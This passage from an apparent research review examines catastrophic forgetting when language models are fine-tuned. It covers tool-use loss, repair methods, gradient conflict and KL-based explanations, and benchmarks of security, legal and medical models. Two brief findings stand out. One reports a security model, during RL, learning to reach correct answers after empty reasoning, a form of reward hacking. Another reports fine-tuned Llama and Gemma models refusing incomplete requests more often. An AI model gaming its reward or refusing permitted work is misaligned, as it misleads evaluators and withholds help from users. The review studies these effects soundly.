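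The held-out questions make this strong evidence that the facts survived. But the repair was large, and recalling someone's birthday is much simpler than planning a long task. Kotha's explanation and Zheng's are hard to tell apart in practice, because a model that infers the wrong task may give the same wrong answers as one that can't apply its knowledge to the right task. The explanations differ mainly in the remedy, since Kotha's suggests that a suitable prompt could be enough, while Zheng and colleagues recovered the ability by retraining.

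Some direct evidence also suggests that tool use depends on a trigger. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) subtracted a single direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, inside several working models. At the stronger of two settings, all six models with reported results stopped calling tools on every request where they had previously called them. Subtracting a random direction of the same size stopped between 5% and 74% of the calls, so the effect was not always specific to the chosen direction. But if such a small change can stop the calls, fine-tuning might also stop them without removing the skill.

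### Skills that repair has not restored

Goedel-Prover's 83.8% covers only BFCL's single-turn tests. Chung and colleagues also report tests of multi-turn conversations, of memory and of recognising when no available tool fits the request. The repaired versions did much worse on these:

| BFCL test (% correct) | Qwen3-32B | After maths SFT | Repaired with 100 records | With 1,000 | With 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
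| Single-turn calls | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Multi-turn, basic | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Multi-turn, long context | 33.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Memory, using summaries | 37.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Recognising that no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |

The specialised model's 95.8% in the last row means little, because a model that hardly ever calls a tool will rarely call one by mistake. After the repair, it called tools far too readily. Chung and colleagues think this is because every record in the repair data included a tool call, so the model had no examples of when not to call one.

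The multi-turn results matter more for end-to-end tasks. The best repair restored less than half of the original basic multi-turn score. Adding more records eventually lowered the score, and a version repaired with 120,000 records scored 2%. These results don't prove that the skill was erased, since all the records used the same search tool and a more varied repair might have worked better. But an evaluator who stopped at 100 records and checked only single calls would greatly overestimate how much agentic skill had returned.

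General-purpose repairs also tend to be incomplete. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least three percentage points in 30 of the 126 comparisons and rose by at least three in 55. Their repair filters the change in the weights, keeping its largest components and discarding the rest as noise. On average, it reversed about 81% of the damage and kept 73% of the unplanned improvements. Blending each model with its base reversed about 76% of the damage and kept 56% of the improvements. Both methods use the base model's weights, so neither can show how much ability the fine-tuned weights had retained.

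In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and added a small network that corrects the model's output. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on general benchmarks. That figure includes the score the models had kept after fine-tuning, so they must have recovered a smaller share of what they had lost. Some of the improvement may also be new learning rather than recovered skill, because the researchers developed the repair using general questions with correct answers.

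An incomplete recovery might only mean that nobody has found the right repair yet. It is better evidence of erasure when the same repair works on one damaged model but not on another. Xu and colleagues made this comparison by training copies of Yi-6B to forget 100 batches of text, one after another. The original model had 78.9% accuracy on this text. Training with small steps reduced accuracy to 9.1%, and a short round of retraining brought it back to 80.0%. Training with steps six times as large reduced it to zero, and the same kind of retraining raised it to only 2.1%.

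Retraining on the forgotten text could have taught it to the model again, but the researchers also tested text they had never asked the model to forget. Accuracy on this other text fell from 65.5% to 6.2% after unlearning with small steps, then returned to 65.0% after retraining, even though the retraining didn't include it. With large steps, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. Both models scored poorly before retraining, but internal activity had shifted more than ten times as far from the original in the model that did not recover. Both had been through deliberate unlearning, which is more destructive than ordinary training in a field, so the experiment shows that erasure can happen but not that it is common.

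Suppression and erasure can also occur together. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts, and its recall of facts it already knew collapsed early. The researchers then removed the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix, and most of the old facts came back. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. One shared component could hardly contain all those separate facts, so the model must have kept most of them.

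A slower decline remained after this correction, and Palit and colleagues attribute it to changes that affect each fact separately. They consider only this part a lasting loss. Their result seems to conflict with that of Abro and Tahir, who recovered lost abilities by keeping the largest components and discarding the small ones. The two experiments trained models on different material and tested different abilities, so the damage may lie in different places. Palit and colleagues studied only recall in a single pretrained model, so their findings may not apply to planning or tool use.

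Some erasure may be unavoidable in a model that has no spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that current language models can store about two to four bits per parameter. They trained a model with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens of mostly English and Spanish text, far more than it could absorb, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even when they penalised changes to its earlier predictions, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining improved at Spanish without losing English.

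This matters most for small models with very long pretraining, which are popular because they are cheap to run. Larger models forgot less in the same experiments. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small released model, on a language for designing computer chips. A similar penalty almost eliminated the loss on tests of science and general knowledge, so even this model apparently had capacity left for the new material.

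## How training on one subject changes skills it never practised

A model can lose a skill even when it has spare capacity, because its skills share weights. For example, many of the weights that help it recall tax law also help it plan and call tools. Training that adjusts these weights for one purpose also changes the other skills, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't measure whether those skills get better or worse.

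### What one training step does to an old skill

Training measures how badly a model does on a set of examples with a number called the loss. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data, so the weights change by −η g_new, where η is the learning rate. The effect on an old skill also depends on that skill's own gradient:

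change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step also improves the old skill. If it is negative, the step damages that skill, which Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, call interference.

Take an imaginary model with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. Its gradient is (3, 1) for tax questions and (−2, 1) for tool use. One step of tax training changes the losses as follows:

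- tax: −0.01 × (3×3 + 1×1) = −0.10
- tool use: −0.01 × (−2×3 + 1×1) = +0.05

The first weight does all the damage, since lowering it helps with tax but hurts tool use. Lowering the second weight helps with both.

A trainer who knew both gradients could avoid the harm by removing the conflicting part of the tax gradient. This leaves (1, 2), whose dot product with (−2, 1) is zero. A step in that direction lowers the tax loss by 0.05, half as much as before, and leaves the tool-use loss roughly unchanged. Singh and colleagues show that this works for any old task whose gradient the trainer has stored. But ordinary fine-tuning never calculates g_old. Its loss is an average over the training examples, so if none of them contains a tool call, forgetting how to make one doesn't raise the loss.

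The formula holds only for small steps. After long training on a skill, a model may be close to the lowest loss it can reach on that skill. The gradient there is nearly zero, so the first step of training on another subject barely changes that loss. But moving away from a minimum in most directions raises the loss, roughly with the square of the distance. A long run of narrow training can therefore harm a skill that seemed safe at the start.

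In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on five language models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on questions it had got wrong, then counted how many of its previously correct answers became wrong. Qwen2.5 7B forgot 46.0% of the medical exam questions whose gradients conflicted most with the training data, but only 1.2% of those with the weakest conflict. For Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding figures on the same exam were 12.6% and 11.1%, so the strength of the conflict barely predicted what that model forgot.

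These figures are correlations, but Yang and colleagues also intervened by freezing every weight that contributed negatively to the dot product, typically between half and three-quarters of all weights, and training the rest. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 3B learned 119 new medical answers and lost 160 old ones. With the conflicting weights frozen, it also learned 119 but lost none.

Since the model learned just as much, weaker training can't explain the protection. I count this as the best causal evidence for gradient conflict.

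However, the method had access to the questions the researchers used to measure forgetting, and the old and new questions came from the same exam. The experiment did not cover planning or tool use.

### Training data without planning or tools

Short question-and-answer data conflicts with a model's habits of calling tools and reasoning in writing before it answers. Suppose a model given a tax question starts with a tool call 60% of the time, with written reasoning 30% of the time and with the letter of an answer 10% of the time. If the training example contains only the letter, the training step raises the letter's score in proportion to 0.9 (1 minus its probability) and lowers the scores of the tool call and the written reasoning in proportion to their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3. The score of the tool call, which was the model's strongest habit, falls the most.

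The training examples contain different facts, but they all push the model towards answering immediately, so this effect accumulates. After thousands of examples, the model may skip planning even on tasks that need it.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Training Qwen3 on multiple-choice medical questions lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, by 32.5 percentage points. The drop was only 2.5 points when the researchers used gradients to choose which of these questions to train on. Both versions used multiple-choice questions, so the format alone can't account for the larger drop. The final GSM8K score was 44.1% with ordinary training, 53.4% with random selection and 61.8% with gradient-based selection.

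Goedel-Prover-V2 nearly stopped calling tools after training on formal mathematics, where the answers are proofs. So the damage doesn't require training on short answers, and leaving tool calls out of the training data may be enough to cause it.

RL can also push a model towards short answers if the reward depends only on the final result. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalised responses of fewer than 20 words to stop their models from giving very short answers.

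The evidence that short answers cause the loss is only correlational. None of these studies tested this directly by training two copies of a model on the same facts, one with one-line answers and the other with worked solutions, and then comparing their planning and tool use.

### Distance from the original model

Nobody can calculate a gradient for every skill a model has. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for something easier to measure that would still predict forgetting. The best predictor they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task:

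KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y to a question, and π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the original gave often.

In this invented example, a question has two correct answers and one wrong one:

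| Model | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answer C | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Trained on its own attempts | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Trained on outside answers | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.19 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the second has moved about seven times as far from the starting model. RL mostly shifts probability from the model's wrong attempts to its right ones, so A and B can keep their original proportions. SFT trains the model to copy an outside author, so if that author always chose B, the model has to give up A, even though A was also correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the correct solution closest to the starting model, where closeness is measured by KL with the two models swapped.

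One study compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Qwen2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings. It then tested the model on six general benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU. RL improved the new skill with little loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only with a greater loss of old skills.

KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. Those measures may have done worse because forgetting depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

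Three further experiments went beyond correlation:

- In the toy setting, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.
- SFT on answers from an RL-trained model preserved old skills about as well as RL itself.
- On the chemistry questions, they compared four training methods. The two that used the model's own attempts preserved old skills better, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

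Together these are good evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the training algorithm. The evidence for KL itself is weaker, because the researchers controlled it directly only in the toy experiment. They also say they can't explain why a large shift on the new task should disrupt old skills.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation by proving that SFT can cause errors in a simple classifier even when every training answer is correct. The classifier gives each possible output, such as "4" or "four", a score for its meaning plus a score for its style. If the teacher prefers some styles, SFT raises their scores on the kind of prompt that appears in the new task. On a borderline prompt, a preferred style of the wrong answer can then outscore every style of the right one. RL rewards all correct styles equally, so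 it doesn't create this preference. The proof covers only a limited period of training and requires a teacher whose preference is stronger for one meaning than the other. It also assumes that the starting model has no style preferences, whereas real language models start with many.

If distance on the new task causes forgetting, penalising that distance should reduce it. The results are mixed:

- In image classification, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference.
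- Luo and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning without consistently improving the final scores.
- Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, added a KL penalty to SFT on maths. For Qwen3-4B, it cut the loss on general benchmarks from 4.6 points to 1.5. For Qwen2.5-32B, the loss rose from 3.2 points to 3.9, even though the model also learned much less maths.

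Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty measures distance in the wrong place. What matters is how much the model's behaviour has changed on the old tasks, and the new task is a good guide to that only if it resembles them. They prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H × KL_old / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens and KL_old is the average divergence per token on the old task. This is a guarantee, not a forecast. For responses of 1,000 tokens scored from 0 to 1, it allows a total loss of skill once KL_old reaches 0.002, so it promises very little about long agentic tasks.

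In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with SFT, then continued with RL. The RL model kept more of its old skills than the SFT model, even though its KL from the original was larger. It also shared about 68% of the original's important attention heads (components that move information between tokens), compared with 52% for the SFT model. The researchers suggest that preserving these heads protects old skills. But they identified the heads using chemistry questions rather than tasks that test the old skills, and did not test whether preserving them would prevent forgetting. They measured KL on the old tasks, so the result doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured it on the new one.

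RL doesn't always prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five visual reasoning tasks in a row. Its average score on a set of general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with a common form of RL, and to 44.9% with SFT. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, RL prevented catastrophic forgetting only in combination with the other components the researchers had identified. Forgetting returned when they replaced RL with SFT or removed any one of those components.

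### Confident conflicts

Diao and colleagues tried to find out which parts of an outside answer cause the damage. For each token in the training data, they recorded the probability the model gave it and the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. They call a token with low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict", because the model strongly predicted a different token. For example, the model might give "salary" nearly all the probability when the next word in the text is "emoluments".

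The researchers say that such tokens produce very large gradients. A small calculation suggests that which scores the gradient changes matters as well as its size. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1%. If it gives 98% to a single rival, the gradient on the scores has a length of about 1.39. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the length is about 1.00. The first gradient is only 40% larger, but it sharply lowers the score of one token the model strongly expected, while the second spreads the reduction over 99 alternatives.

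In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues ignored tokens that were in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the loss of general ability, which is evidence from intervention. They then developed a gentler method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), which gives each token a weight according to the model's uncertainty. They tried it on medical reasoning with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and on tool use with Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

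| Training | Score in the field | MMLU | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: before | 72.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 86.1 |
| Medicine: SFT | 73.6 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 81.3 |
| Medicine: EAFT | 73.7 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
| Tool use: before | 60.5 | 77.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Tool use: SFT | 61.4 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 74.8 |
| Tool use: EAFT | 60.8 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 77.5 |

The field score is the average of three medical tests in the first half of the table and the BFCL score in the second half. The general average also includes a Chinese-language test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

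Medical SFT raised the medicine score by one point but lowered the instruction-following score by 9.7 points. MMLU fell by only one point, so an evaluator who ran only knowledge tests would have missed most of the damage. Training on tool use also hurt instruction following, so agentic data doesn't automatically protect every skill an agent needs.

EAFT avoided about two-thirds of the loss in general ability from training on medicine and 43% of the loss from training on tool use, with similar scores in the trained field. It is therefore unlikely that EAFT preserved general ability by learning less, at least in medicine. With training on maths, a method that weighted tokens by probability alone lost 3.0 points of general ability, compared with 1.0 for EAFT, so using entropy seems to help. But EAFT reduces the weight of every token the model is confident about, including those it already predicts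 correctly, so it is a less precise test of confident conflicts than the pilot.

Some of the conflicting tokens also contain information the model needs to learn. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the model's maths score fell to 65.6, below its score of 68.3 before any training.

In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting during fine-tuning on medicine, law and finance by selecting examples with typical gradients. They suggest that examples with unusually large gradients can conflict with what a model has already learned. Their method also drops examples that are too easy, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing conflicting examples alone.

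Confident conflicts should be rare in RL, because a model seldom produces a token to which it assigns a very low probability. This fits the finding that RL usually causes less forgetting. But confident conflicts largely fail to explain the losses that Luo and colleagues measured after RL, so they can't be the only cause.

### How far RL-trained agents generalise

A model can keep its old skills after training without getting better at tasks it didn't practise. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with RL in five environments, one at a time: online shopping, web search, a crafting game, household tasks and a grid world. In the environment where they had trained, the 3B model gained an average of 51 points and the 7B model 41. In the other four environments, each model gained only about 3 points on average.

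That small average combines large gains and large losses. Training the 7B model on search raised its shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks reward precise queries. According to the gradient formula, training one skill should improve another that needs similar changes to the weights, although Xi and colleagues did not measure gradients. Training the same model in BabyAI, the grid world, lowered its shopping score to 10.3.

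Unlike the shopping environment, BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues studied the agent's behaviour and concluded that it had come to depend on this list. If so, RL had rewarded a shortcut that worked in training and failed elsewhere. But the 3B model's shopping score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list can't always have this effect. Removing the list from BabyAI and repeating the training would test the explanation.

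Skills that the agents had already practised with RL held up much better. A 7B model trained on shopping scored 86.5 on that task, and 86.3 after further training on the crafting game. But when a model trained on the crafting game was then trained on BabyAI, its score on shopping, which it had never practised, fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

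## Measured losses in models specialised for security, medicine and biology

Several groups have tested the general skills of models specialised for security, law, medicine and biology. They report losses ranging from about one percentage point to more than twenty. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in training. Some of it arises because researchers often compare a specialised model with a model other than the one it was fine-tuned from.

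### Security models built on Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a small open-weight model that Meta trained to follow instructions. Trend Micro, a security company, built its Primus models on it. Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct on the plain pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, tested all of these models on the same questions:

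| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Primus-Base | Primus-Merged | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability classification (CTIBench-RCM) | 55.8 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| Security multiple choice (CTIBench-MCQA) | 61.7 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Severity prediction (CTIBench-VSP) | 81.5 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| IFEval | 79.1 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 32.7 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
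| MMLU | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 35.5 |

Most of the figures are percentages of correct answers. Severity prediction measures how close the model's estimate is to the official one, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply.

Primus-Base gives the cleanest comparison because Trend Micro trained it directly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026). It gained 8.1 points at classifying vulnerabilities but lost 10.5 points on IFEval and 9.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the vulnerability gain or the IFEval loss, because repeated runs of the vulnerability test varied by less than a point and IFEval has about 500 prompts.

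Trend Micro's model lost only 2.9 points on MMLU, far less than it lost on IFEval. The larger IFEval loss is not surprising, because Trend Micro used continued pretraining, which gives little practice at following instructions. Diao and colleagues' medical SFT also lowered IFEval scores far more than MMLU scores.

The gain in security knowledge was narrower than the vulnerability score suggests. Primus-Base improved by 3.5 points on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, but it scored about a point below Llama on two other sets of security questions, SecBench and SecEval. It also got worse at predicting severity. That test requires a coded string in an exact format, and Weerawardhena and colleagues gave malformed strings the largest possible error. A model that has become worse at following instructions can therefore score lower even if it has kept its security knowledge. Counting the malformed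 answers would show how often this happened.

Primus-Merged, which Trend Micro made by combining the weights of different models, recovers about half of the IFEval and MATH points that Primus-Base lost. It is also slightly better than Primus-Base at classifying vulnerabilities. So Primus-Base's losses were larger than necessary for the gain in knowledge.

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct's results are harder to interpret. Cisco trained the pretrained Llama model on security text, then taught it to follow instructions with SFT and DPO. Comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct therefore compares Cisco's instruction training with Meta's. Cisco's model leads by two points on IFEval, which suggests that its instruction training was about as good on that test. The lead can't show that security training leaves instruction following unharmed, because most of the security training took place before the model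 had learned to follow instructions.

The 7.7-point deficit on MMLU has at least two possible causes. The security text may have displaced general knowledge, or Meta's instruction training may have taught its model to use its knowledge better. Comparing the pretrained Llama model with Cisco's model before its instruction training would distinguish between these causes. Weerawardhena and colleagues ran only the Cisco half of this comparison, and only on security questions. They tested Cisco's model before and after instruction training, with five solved examples in the prompt, and found almost no difference on three tests, so the instruction training had removed little of the model's security knowledge.

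DeepHat, another security model in the same report, scored 46.2% on MATH, against 69.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This gap does not measure the loss from fine-tuning, because DeepHat's developers started from a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which the report does not test.

### The same models in a different test harness

Another team at Cisco later tested several of these models again. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, used different software and prompts. The table gives each model's difference from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points:

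| Test | Primus-Merged, 2025 report | Primus-Merged, 2026 report | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, 2025 report | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | +10.8 | +13.4 | +13.4 | +17.3 |
| IFEval | −5.3 | −5.7 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| MATH | −5.2 | −8.1 | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| MMLU | −1.9 | −1.6 | −7.7 | −3.8 |

The loss of instruction following in Primus-Merged is almost the same in both reports, which makes it more credible. Foundation-Sec's small lead on IFEval appears in only one of them. For IFEval, the 2025 report counts a prompt as passed only if the model follows every instruction in it, while the 2026 report counts each instruction separately.

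Foundation-Sec's MMLU deficit is half as large in the second report. Yang and colleagues put five solved examples in each MMLU prompt, so format may have caused part of the original deficit.

DeepHat's results changed far more. Its vulnerability classification score fell from 66.4% in the first report to 43.4% in the second, and its severity prediction score fell from 80.8 to 4.5. Yang and colleagues explain that their software reads the answer from the last line of the reply, and DeepHat often put it elsewhere. The score of 4.5 therefore barely measures what DeepHat knows about severity, though the formatting failure would still be a weakness in an agent.

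Gains on security tests can also be misleading, because a model trained on a test's questions could score well by reproducing memorised answers. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several public training sets for questions from security tests. One training set, Primus-Reasoning, contained exact matches for 83% of the vulnerability classification test, because its creators had used CTIBench tasks to build it. The report does not say that the two Primus models in its table were trained on this data, so their scores may be sound.

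Yang and colleagues built a test of the same kind from 3,000 more recent vulnerabilities, which the older models are unlikely to have seen. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 47.3% of them correctly, Primus-Merged 55.0% and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct 61.6%. Foundation-Sec kept most of its lead over Llama, while Primus-Merged's lead shrank from 13.4 points to 7.7. Memorised answers could explain the drop, but so could differences between the old and new vulnerabilities. Both models still classified the newer vulnerabilities better than Llama did, so some of the gain in knowledge is real.

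The same team trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning to write out its reasoning before answering. It scored 2.5 points below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on IFEval and 2.5 points above it on a set of difficult reasoning problems. During early RL runs, the model learned to give correct final answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning. In one example, its entire reasoning was the word "No". The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing discouraged this until the researchers added a penalty. A knowledge test scored only on final answers would not have revealed the problem, but an agent that reasoned this way would probably plan badly.

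### Security training mixed with general data

The MiST models show much smaller losses than Primus. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 on security material and included general instruction data throughout. The table gives scores after SFT, with the "security average" covering 13 tests:

| Model | Security average | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) |
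|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| MiST-8B | 62.4 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6 | 91.1 | 81.6 | 94.0 |
| MiST-32B | 62.9 | 90.2 | 81.8 | 93.4 |

MiST-8B scored almost 14 points higher than Qwen3-8B on security and 1.6 points lower on IFEval. The comparison has the same flaw as Foundation-Sec's, because MiST-8B started from the pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and not from Qwen3-8B, which Qwen's developers had instruction-trained themselves.

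MiST-32B was trained from the finished Qwen3-32B because its developers had no pretrained-only version to use, so the two models can be compared directly. MiST-32B lost only 0.9 points on IFEval and gained 8.3 on security. A final round of preference optimisation on general data brought its IFEval score to within 0.2 points of the original model's.

Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the general data preserved the general skills, which is plausible but unproven. Primus-Base and MiST-32B differ in size, type of training, training data and model family. Any of these differences could explain why one lost ten points on IFEval and the other lost one.

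### Changes in behaviour after training on law and medicine

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the model family matters by using the same training settings for seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues trained each model on legal data and, separately, on medical data, then compared it with its original version. About half of the supervised fine-tuning data was general.

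CapTrack uses 30 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 14,500 test items, and sorts what they measure into three groups:

- What a model can do when the prompt is ideal, such as recalling facts, solving problems and working in several languages.
- What it will do by default, such as whether it agrees to answer, how much it covers and how long its replies are.
- How it carries out a request, including following instructions, keeping to a format, calling tools and remembering earlier turns in a conversation.

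The second group covers changes of habit, such as shorter and vaguer answers, that an evaluator might otherwise mistake for lost knowledge.

The changes are relative to the original score, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as −10%. These are averages for each family after SFT on the legal data:

| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, maths and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
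| Coverage of relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | mild loss |
| Tool use | −7.2% | loss under 5%, if any | loss under 5%, if any |

Llama models lost 13.5% of their instruction-following performance in CapTrack, and Primus-Base fell from 79.1 to 68.6 on IFEval, a relative loss of 13.3%. The close match is partly luck, because CapTrack's figure averages several model sizes and includes a second test. Still, Llama models lost about the same share of this skill in two different fields, under two different kinds of training.

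Qwen was far steadier, and MiST is a Qwen model, which weakens the case that MiST's general data kept its losses small. Half of CapTrack's SFT data was general, yet Llama still lost a good deal. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with entirely general data, the losses were no smaller overall, so the legal content was not the main cause.

Qwen models can lose skills too, though. The model that lost instruction following in Diao and colleagues' medical training was a small Qwen3. In CapTrack, Qwen lost 5.3% on tool use after preference optimisation, while Llama's loss on tool use came after SFT. The best model family to start from may therefore depend on the training method. The same step size can also change one model more than another, so identical settings don't guarantee equally strong training. A model that learned little would also look stable, so the losses need to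 be compared with each model's gains on legal tasks.

Llama's loss in tool use came mainly from tasks that needed tool calls over several turns. Similarly, the repaired Goedel-Prover recovered most of its single calls but few of its multi-turn ones. Two results are too few to establish that multi-turn skill is generally more fragile, but if it is, a benchmark of single calls will underestimate the damage to an agent.

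Some of the largest changes were in the models' willingness to answer. When a request left out information needed to complete it, Gemma attempted an answer 54.9% less often and Llama 17.5% less often, because both refused more. Declining an incomplete request can be sensible, and Thede and colleagues point out that not every change is harmful. But tests of hazardous capability often give sparse instructions, so refusing in this way would lower a model's score even if it had lost no skill.

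Shorter replies may also be connected to weaker reasoning. After SFT, Llama used 13.6% fewer reasoning steps and its problem-solving score fell by 8.2%. This fits the idea that training on brief answers teaches a model to leave out reasoning steps. But CapTrack did not vary the length of the training answers, so it can't show that brevity caused the lower score.

Standard tests can miss such changes entirely. After training on legal data, Qwen's 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on an IFEval-type measure, but its score on multilingual tasks fell by 16.4%.

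### Model size and lucky guesses

The largest models in CapTrack did not consistently keep their skills better than smaller ones. Size clearly helped only with citing the right source, although some other losses, including those in maths, occurred mainly in the small and medium models.

Harmon and colleagues compared models question by question on 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects and found that larger models forgot less. For example, forgetting decreased slightly with size among Qwen2.5 models after continued pretraining on code. They saw the same trend after instruction tuning.

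Comparing a model's individual answers before and after fine-tuning can reveal losses that an average conceals. Suppose its accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. It might have gone from right to wrong on 15% of the questions and from wrong to right on 5%. The 15% matters because learning a fact about tax law does not make up for forgetting one about chemistry.

Some of these changes are only luck, because a model that doesn't know the answer still picks the right letter a quarter of the time. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the number of changes that guessing should produce. They assume that a model either knows an answer or chooses at random among the k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is

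x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

and the share that should change from right to wrong by chance is

x(before) × (1 − a(after))

In the example, x is 0.20 / 3, or about 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% of questions that the model gets wrong afterwards gives 2%, so adjusted forgetting is 13% instead of 15%. The same calculation in the other direction reduces the newly correct answers from 5% to 3%.

The correction is probably too small. It uses the model's overall error rate of 30%, but a model that guessed on a question before fine-tuning will probably guess on it again afterwards, and a random guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. On that assumption, luck would explain the apparent forgetting on 5% of all questions, and real forgetting would be about 10%. The formula can therefore overstate forgetting, especially for a model that had high accuracy before fine-tuning.

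This error might also exaggerate the advantage of large models in Harmon and colleagues' results. Large models usually answer more questions correctly, so they guess less often and fewer of their answers can change by luck. If the correction removes too few of these chance changes, small models will appear to forget more than they do. The effect could be minor, but recalculating the trend with a stronger correction would show whether it is.

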